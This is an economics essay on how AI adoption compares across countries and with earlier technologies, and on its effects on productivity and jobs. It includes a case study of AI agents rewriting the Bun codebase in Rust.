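In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 32 per cent in the six European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. Among those six, Britain had the highest rate, at 36 per cent, and Italy the lowest, at 26 per cent. The gap in time spent using AI was wider. Americans used it for 5.2 per cent of their working hours, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

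The countries differ more in their use of AI than in their access to it, as with the recent technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied. People in Italy can open ChatGPT as easily as people in the United States. Yet between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by about 1 point or less in Germany, France and Italy.

Differences in occupations, industries, firm size and workers' backgrounds account for 55 per cent of the gap. Whether employers encourage their staff to use AI accounts for almost all the rest. Employers who provided AI tools also had more employees using them, but training made no clear difference. This fits earlier research that attributed Europe's smaller gains from computers in the 1990s and 2000s to weaker management. It doesn't prove that a German firm could close the gap by encouraging its staff to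 use AI, because managers may be more encouraging where their staff are already enthusiastic.

Workers estimated that AI saved 2.3 per cent of working hours in the United States and between 1.0 and 1.8 per cent in the European countries. The difference amounts to 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of output per hour. It adds to a much larger gap that opened before generative AI existed. Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour grew by 85 per cent in the United States and by 29 per cent in the euro area.

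### Are young workers losing out?

The most worrying evidence about jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. According to a summary by Yotzov and colleagues, they found that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16 per cent.

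The decline is relative to the number of young people in less exposed jobs. If that number stayed level, 84 young people now work in exposed jobs for every 100 before. If it grew, the actual fall is smaller. The estimate accounts for anything that affects a whole firm, so a company's overall decline isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. But it can't rule out other causes that affected particular occupations. For example, software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and needed fewer new programmers afterwards.

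Later checks give a mixed picture:

- Other research on young workers found that firms were hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing the ones they had, according to Soto and colleagues. That would explain why unemployment overall has stayed moderate.
- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or employment in Denmark. Their data end in 2024, when AI could do much less.
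- A study of national accounts data, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) describes, linked AI to higher productivity and less use of labour. But in its main model the workforce became younger and less educated, the opposite of what the payroll records suggest.
- Bick and colleagues found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and its total employment, in Europe or the United States.

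These findings are largely compatible, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of any industry's workforce and could have trouble finding work without changing the industry's total employment. Carollo and colleagues similarly see some effect on people early in their careers and in some narrow occupations, small and mixed effects overall, and most of the transition still to come. Freelancers may have been affected sooner. A study cited by Yotzov and colleagues found that ChatGPT cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50 per cent and raised demand for machine-learning programmers by 24 per cent.

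In the executive survey, larger, more productive and better-paying companies were more likely to use AI, while older companies were less likely to. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), a separate survey of nearly 750 American executives, found that more than half of firms had invested in AI, but many small ones were only starting. The largest gains were in finance and highly skilled services, and they came mostly from new products and higher demand rather than cost cuts.

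### Spending on data centres

Companies that supply AI have spent on it much faster than their customers have found uses for it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested a combined $412 billion in 2025, or about 1.31 per cent of US output, according to TechInformed. That figure could overstate or understate AI spending, because it includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI but leaves out some of the data centres these companies lease.

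This spending raises economic output as soon as it happens, whether or not anyone benefits from the AI. Soto and colleagues found that software, data centres and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because the country imports much of the equipment, and imports don't count towards its output. Strong growth during a building boom is therefore poor evidence that AI is making other businesses more productive.

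The boom also affects people who have nothing to do with AI. Prices of memory chips, some other components and software have risen. Carollo and colleagues found the effect large enough to raise the overall inflation rate. The Richmond Fed says AI may be crowding out other work, as leading young researchers leave universities for company laboratories and data centres compete for electricity.

How long the spending lasts depends on what investors expect to earn, and they may have to wait for ordinary firms to learn how to use the AI they have bought. Meanwhile, the equipment will lose value. Much of the fibre that companies laid before the dot-com crash was still useful years later, but if GPU computing keeps getting cheaper at its 2015–2022 rate, the computing power of a chip bought today will cost about 60 per cent less in five years.

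## How far do earlier waves predict the effects of advanced AI?

Forecasters draw different lessons from the history of computing about how soon advanced AI will have its effects. Advanced AI here means systems that could do most of the office and research work that skilled people do today. Some forecasters expect the delays seen in earlier waves to recur because organisations still change slowly. Others expect much shorter delays because people already have the devices and networks that AI needs. Still others think history will be a poor guide if AI takes over the inventing and reorganising that people had to do in every earlier wave.

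### Why might the old delays recur?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect profound effects, but Narayanan says in slides with the same title that these will unfold "over decades".

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes four steps between an invention and its effects. Researchers build a more capable model, companies turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up only the first step. By this reasoning, neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing new model should change estimates of how soon the effects will come.

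People have been slow to adopt some uses of AI. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. About 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. AI also tends to speed up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier technologies had already made them quick. In some fields it mostly intensifies competition. In a lawsuit, for example, neither client is better off if both sides can file twice as many motions.

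The figure for reasoning models can also support the opposite view. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the software began choosing automatically when to reason for longer, and the use of reasoning rose sharply because users no longer needed to learn a new skill. Air traffic control is a better example of a lasting obstacle. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it, and replacing it requires governments and airlines to agree, which a software update cannot achieve.

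A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that adoption is slow in dangerous work and that test scores can overstate usefulness, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's effects. A bigger problem is that their view is hard to test, because they expect 2027 to look much like 2025 and decline to describe 2035 or 2045. Their most testable claim, made in another essay they published in 2025, is that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects.

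### Frey's verification tax

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026), he argues that computers mostly gave people a faster way to get something they already trusted. A spreadsheet could contain a bad assumption, but its arithmetic was reliable, and a document found online was the same as the one in the library. AI writes the document itself and can be wrong in ways that look plausible, so someone who knows the subject has to check it, which Frey calls the verification tax. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for invented citations that opposing lawyers had found in one of its court filings.

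Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build the same idea into an economic model. A firm gives a task to AI when

cost of computing + wage × checking time < wage × time to do the task by hand

Cheaper computing reduces the cost of generating work with AI, but not the time people spend checking it. If a person needs ten hours to write a report and three hours to check one written by AI, AI can make that person at most 3.3 times as productive, even if the computing is free.

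Frey's evidence comes from two experiments. In one, customer-support staff, whose work was standardised and easy to check, became about 14 per cent more productive with an AI assistant, and beginners gained the most. In the other, experienced programmers working on software they knew well took about 19 per cent longer with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting.

However, that experiment used tools from early 2025, and the tools had improved a great deal by early 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that technical workers told the testing organisation METR by then that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. People are poor judges of this, and the programmers in the experiment had also thought AI was speeding them up. Checking time depends on how often the AI is wrong and how easily a machine can find the errors, and both can change.

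We can estimate roughly what AI would have to do to prove Frey wrong. From 1995 to 2004, American labour productivity grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster than in the previous two decades, which left it about 14 per cent above its old trend. By Bick and colleagues' conversion, AI would have to save about 18 per cent of working hours to have the same effect. In spring 2026, workers estimated that it saved 2.2 per cent. To reach 18 per cent, they would have to use AI about eight times as much, or in roughly half of all working hours. Chatbots that people consult now and then are a long way from that. But the calculation doesn't cover agents that work unattended, which are the subject of most forecasts of advanced AI.

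### How much of the delay has already gone?

In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) argue for a shorter delay. Steam and electricity took decades to spread, whereas a company can offer a new AI model to millions of people within days. They cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months and conclude that the gains could come "on compressed timescales, if effectively integrated".

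Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this figure measures curiosity. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users, and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. But growth continued, and by February 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues.

A better argument for shorter delays is that the main cause of the old ones may not apply to AI. Business computers took more than forty years to raise national productivity growth, but for most of that time firms owned too few of them. Bresnahan estimated that reorganising took early users about five years and those who copied them perhaps another five. If firms adopting AI can skip the years of buying equipment, a delay of about a decade remains. Counting from ChatGPT's release, early users would see large gains around 2027 and the rest around 2032.

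But it isn't clear that the count should start with ChatGPT. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Counting from December 2025 moves the dates to about 2030 and 2035. A firm that reorganised around chatbots in 2024 may also have to reorganise again for agents, whereas companies that moved from mainframes to servers knew roughly what they were moving to.

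New firms could shorten the delay because they have no old procedures to replace. Esposito and Zhang found that by 1998, firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later accounted for 42 per cent of American payroll jobs. From 1982 to 1998, new firms created an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million. Two studies they cite found 10 to 20 per cent more new firms in industries where AI helps most with the work of starting one. The figures up to 1998 cover the whole economy, including restaurants and builders that owed little to computers, and even so new firms took twenty years to reach 42 per cent.

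### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang also compare AI with electricity, personal computers and the internet. They count years from what they consider the first usable product: the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo in 1896, the ready-made personal computers of 1977, the commercial internet of 1995 and OpenAI's GPT-2 in February 2019. By this count, 45 per cent of American workers used generative AI after seven years. The internet reached 42 per cent after six years, and computers reached 46 per cent after sixteen. They conclude that AI has spread quickly, but not uniquely so.

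GPT-2 is an odd choice for a first usable product, because it did little better than guessing on the multiple-choice exam that later models nearly mastered, and hardly anyone used it at work. The table uses the same survey results with different starting dates.

| Starting point | Computers at work (46% in 1993) | Internet at work (42% in 2001) | Generative AI at work (45% in spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
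| Early landmark | LEO, 1951: 42 years | Arpanet, 1969: 32 years | AlexNet, 2012: 13½ years |
| Esposito and Zhang's choice | Ready-made PCs, 1977: 16 years | Commercial traffic, 1995: 6 years | GPT-2, 2019: 7 years |
| Mass-market product | IBM PC, 1981: 12 years | Flat-rate America Online, 1996: 5 years | ChatGPT, 2022: 3½ years |

In every row, AI spread two to three and a half times as fast as computers. But people who argue about this sometimes compare dates from different rows. If they count computers from LEO and AI from ChatGPT, AI spread twelve times as fast, while if they count computers from the IBM PC and AI from AlexNet, it spread slightly slower. AI's lead over the internet also depends on the row, and with Esposito and Zhang's dates the internet spread faster.

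The choice matters even more for a forecast of when AI will raise productivity. American productivity growth sped up in 1995. The next table pairs a milestone in computing with one in AI, on the assumption that AI will take as long as computers did to speed up productivity growth.

| Milestone in computing | Years until 1995 | Paired milestone in AI | Implied date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC, 1981 | 14 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2036 |
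| Ready-made PCs, 1977 | 18 | GPT-2, 2019 | 2037 |
| Microprocessor, 1971 | 24 | AlexNet, 2012 | 2036 |
| LEO, 1951 | 44 | AlexNet, 2012 | 2056 |
| LEO, 1951 | 44 | Paid access to GPT-3, 2020 | 2064 |

The first three rows use Esposito and Zhang's own milestones and agree almost perfectly because the milestones are spaced alike in both technologies, about six years and then about four years apart. The three rows therefore amount to one forecast and don't confirm each other. Starting with LEO, which did the first of the office work that computers later transformed, adds at least twenty years. With electricity as the model, the 23 years from Niagara to the productivity surge of 1919 point to 2042.

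Esposito and Zhang also model how the pace of adoption affects employment. In their model, if AI made computing 50 per cent more efficient overnight, paid hours would fall by 4.6 per cent at once and take about three years to recover. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would never fall by more than about a quarter of one per cent. American job records up to early 2026 show no clear difference between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. They point out that this is consistent with slow adoption, but also with AI having no effect on jobs.

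The model may also be of little use for predicting the effects of advanced AI, because a single 50 per cent improvement is much smaller than the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given ability.

### Could AI do the reorganising itself?

People had to redesign work around steam engines, electric motors and computers. An AI system that could write the software, plan the new procedures and teach the staff would supply many of its own complements. In the threshold formula, the cost of complements would start to fall along with the price of AI. If AI could also do AI research, better models would help produce still better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. No earlier technology could do this without human inventors, so past delays would be a poor guide to how long AI's effects would take.

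*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to test whether that process has taken off. Progress is self-sustaining if it speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. This happens when

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better methods > 1

The return to research is about 1, because methods and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5 points on an index that combines many tests of AI. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

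Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers said that a model from 2026 made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9 per cent a point. The paper concludes that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback is getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they improve tenfold a year, another of the paper's estimates, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, and AI progress would already meet it. But if engineers are really only twice as productive, they gain about 4 per cent a point, which is too little under either assumption. Laboratories have also been using much more computing power for coding agents, and if total research effort is growing faster than threefold, the threshold is higher.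 On the available data, AI research could be above or below the threshold.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI can practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as programming and much of mathematics. It might become far better at these tasks, and at AI research, without becoming much better at running a hospital.

The slowest remaining step limits how fast an organisation can change, which is the best reply to the idea that AI will do its own reorganising. Suppose a bank takes ten years to change how it approves loans: four rewriting software, two testing it, and four agreeing new rules with regulators, retraining staff and winning customers' trust. If AI makes the rewriting 30 times as fast, the change still takes just over six years. If AI also makes the testing ten times as fast, the change takes a little over four years, and further improvements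 in programming make almost no difference.

Programming was probably never most of the cost of business computing. Bresnahan thought that new business procedures cost three to ten times as much as all the technical work. If he was right, free programming would save at most 9 to 25 per cent of the total, and AI would have to help with the procedures to save much more.

In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026), Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft distinguish between using AI to help with tasks, handing tasks over to it, and rebuilding the whole process around it. They expect the largest gains from rebuilding, but list four obstacles: a lack of trust and accountability, data that machines cannot reliably use, processes designed for people, and managers who have more reason to improve the present business than to replace it. AI can clean up data and design a new process, but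 it cannot settle who is liable when an agent makes a bad loan, or make a manager give up a profitable business. Rothschild and colleagues still expect change to come quickly once a competitor shows that a rebuilt process works.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Software is the best place to test these arguments, because rewriting old programs is one of the things that used to slow firms down. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it. Under his supervision, copies of Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days.

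Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig, the old language, into Rust. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Early on, the copies of Claude kept undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. The work then went too slowly, so he divided it among four groups of 16 copies. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two other copies reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

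Willison (2026) put the cost of using the AI at about $165,000, or 31 cents a line, and reported that the new version had been in use since June. The speed may matter more than the price. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that large rewrites used to overrun because others kept adding features to the old version, and the rewriters had to add those too. This can stretch a nine-month job to two years, but the old version changes much less during an 11-day rewrite.

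Rewrites like this remove one of the obstacles identified in the client/server study, where many firms kept their last mainframe because nobody would rewrite specialised programs for a handful of customers. At 31 cents a line, rewriting a 50,000-line program would cost about $15,500, which even a small software company could afford.

Bun was an unusually good candidate, though. It had an automated test suite with a million checks, written in a language that the rewrite did not affect, so Claude could check at once whether the new code behaved like the old. A bank's thirty-year-old loan program may have no such tests, and perhaps nobody at the bank knows everything it does. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. He set out to change nothing that users would notice. Most of the delay at banks and insurers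 came from changing people's jobs, which a rewrite like this does not require.

### Where does the bottleneck go?

When AI speeds up one step, unfinished work can pile up at the next, which in science is often an experiment. Frey cites the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who argue that as AI makes work nearly free to carry out, people's capacity to check it and take responsibility for it becomes the limit.

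AI can help research even if it leaves a backlog of untested ideas. If a laboratory can run ten experiments a month and AI raises the number of good ideas from 12 to 30, the laboratory still runs ten experiments, but it can now choose the best ten of 30 ideas instead of the best ten of 12. The gain depends on how well the scientists, or the AI, can tell which ideas are worth testing. It will be smaller than the increase in ideas suggests until people build more laboratories or automate existing ones.

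The delay before advanced AI has an effect will probably vary with the kind of work. Where a computer can check the result and one organisation controls the whole process, work that took a year can already take weeks. Where the next step is a clinical trial, a new building or an agreement between institutions, the delays seen in earlier waves are a reasonable first estimate. Much of the economy falls between these cases, and there AI could shorten a ten-year reorganisation to four or five years, which would still seem gradual.

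### Would people still get most of the gains?

According to the routine-task account of earlier computing, machines replaced clerks and made professionals more valuable. That pattern depended on there being much work that computers could not do. If advanced AI can also do most of a professional's tasks, an employer will not pay a professional much more than the AI costs for the same work.

Suppose a customer pays $60 for an hour of an analyst's work. AI can do the same job with $20 of computing, and the analyst needs 12 minutes to check the result, which costs $12.

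| Who gets the $60 | Analyst works alone | AI, with many competing suppliers | AI, with a single supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | $60 | $12 | $12 |
| Owner of the AI | $0 | $20 | Up to $48 |
| Customer, as a saving | $0 | $28 | Little or nothing |

Whether this is good for analysts depends on how much more analysis people buy. Each job now takes a fifth as much of an analyst's time as before, so sales would have to rise fivefold to keep the same number of analysts busy. If suppliers compete, the price falls by 47 per cent, from $60 to $32. A fivefold rise in sales is a lot to expect from that price cut, although cheaper cloth increased sales even more in the nineteenth century.

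If sales rise less, the analysts need other work. Optimists point out that new occupations have always appeared. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But they calculate that from 1990 to 2018, employment in newly created job titles was only about 1.1 times the losses in occupations that fell behind the general growth in jobs. New occupations would also help little if AI could do the new work as soon as it appeared. New tasks protect wages only while people have some advantage at them, such as being cheaper, more trusted or physically present.

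In Esposito and Zhang's model, wages are up by 4.4 per cent and consumption by 6.5 per cent after 15 years. However, the model has only one household, which supplies all the work and owns every firm and all the computing power. If income moves from wages to the owners of data centres, the same household still receives it. Most real workers don't own data centres, so the model can't show how they would fare.

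### Will the owners of computing power keep more?

Nordhaus estimated that earlier innovators kept about 2 per cent of the value they created, because competitors copied them and prices fell. So far AI seems to follow the same pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey that asked people what they would need in return for giving up chatbots. The answers implied that users gained substantially more than AI companies took in. Prices for a given level of ability have also fallen very quickly once several companies could offer it.

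This could change if AI speeds up AI research, because a company a few months ahead could turn a small lead into a large one before anyone copied it. The $60 job would then look more like the last column of the table than the middle one. Chips and electricity could also become scarce, which would let their owners charge more even if many AI companies competed. In Esposito and Zhang's model, consumption rises by 8.0 per cent when the supply of computing power responds easily to demand and by 5.7 per cent when it does not.

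Rothschild and colleagues are more worried about the platforms through which people will use AI. A shopping agent could compare every seller and bargain on the customer's behalf. But the large platforms have the money to build such agents and good reason to keep customers inside their own systems. Microsoft kept its profits that way in the 1990s, while computer makers lost theirs to competition.

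As long as several companies sell similar models, customers will probably get most of the gains from advanced AI, as they did in earlier waves of computing. Workers may not get much of them, because people who lose their wages cannot make up the loss by buying cheaper analysis.

### What would it mean for countries without data centres?

Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Comin and Mestieri's work on earlier technologies suggests that differences in how much countries use AI will matter more than differences in when it reaches them.

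Advanced AI could narrow that gap, because it can substitute for some of the complements that poor countries lack, such as skilled workers. A district with one doctor for 20,000 people gains more from a competent AI medical adviser than a city full of specialists does. Similarly, a place with few software engineers gains more from an AI that can program. If Jeffrey Ding is right that the United States gained more from computers than Japan because it had more people who could apply them, an AI that can do that work itself would reduce that advantage.

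Such a country would depend more on access to computing power. In the $60 example, if the data centre is abroad, $20 leaves the country each time, replacing wages that people earned and spent at home. The country still gains if the work is worth enough and the displaced workers find other jobs, but it loses if its main export was the work that AI replaces, which might be call centre work or bookkeeping for foreign firms. A foreign government or company could also cut off access to the data centre, which it could not do with a computer that someone had already bought.

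None of this helps people who are offline, as most people in low-income countries still are. For them the old complements are still missing.

### What can a handful of waves prove?

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about how history works, not about the technology. Those who believe AI will transform society and those who doubt it differ over whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating.

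Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s, accepts that improvement in any single technology eventually slows down. But he thinks a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps speeding up. Narayanan and Kapoor see decades of slow adoption in the history of some of the same machines. Both views are right about part of the record, since chips improved very fast while offices changed slowly.

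In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal output and wrongly predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini think that people who consider a transformation inevitable carry the heavier burden of proof. They also warn that this belief can be partly self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that expect a decisive technology will race to get it first.

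A forecast that rests on a contested view of history can still be right, however. Some questions that were open when Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 have since been answered in practice. For example, it was then a matter of opinion whether AI could rewrite half a million lines of working software, and by the middle of 2026 it had done so.

The lack of cases is harder to overcome. Historians usually compare AI with steam, electricity, computers and the internet, which they chose knowing that these technologies had succeeded. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to transform the economy as electricity had. It did not, so it rarely appears in these comparisons. Leaving out such technologies makes it look as though every major invention eventually succeeds and only the time it takes is uncertain.

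The cases also overlap. Mainframes, personal computers and the internet have different starting dates but share the productivity surge of 1995, so they count as only one separate measurement of how long a general-purpose technology takes to raise national productivity. Electricity provides a second, but two measurements are too few to support a reliable forecast.

Studies of individual firms have far more data. The client/server study followed thousands of computing sites, so it could test several explanations for a delay. A similar study of AI agents could record how long each firm took to rewrite its software, test it, get approval and change people's jobs, and which steps became shorter as the models improved.
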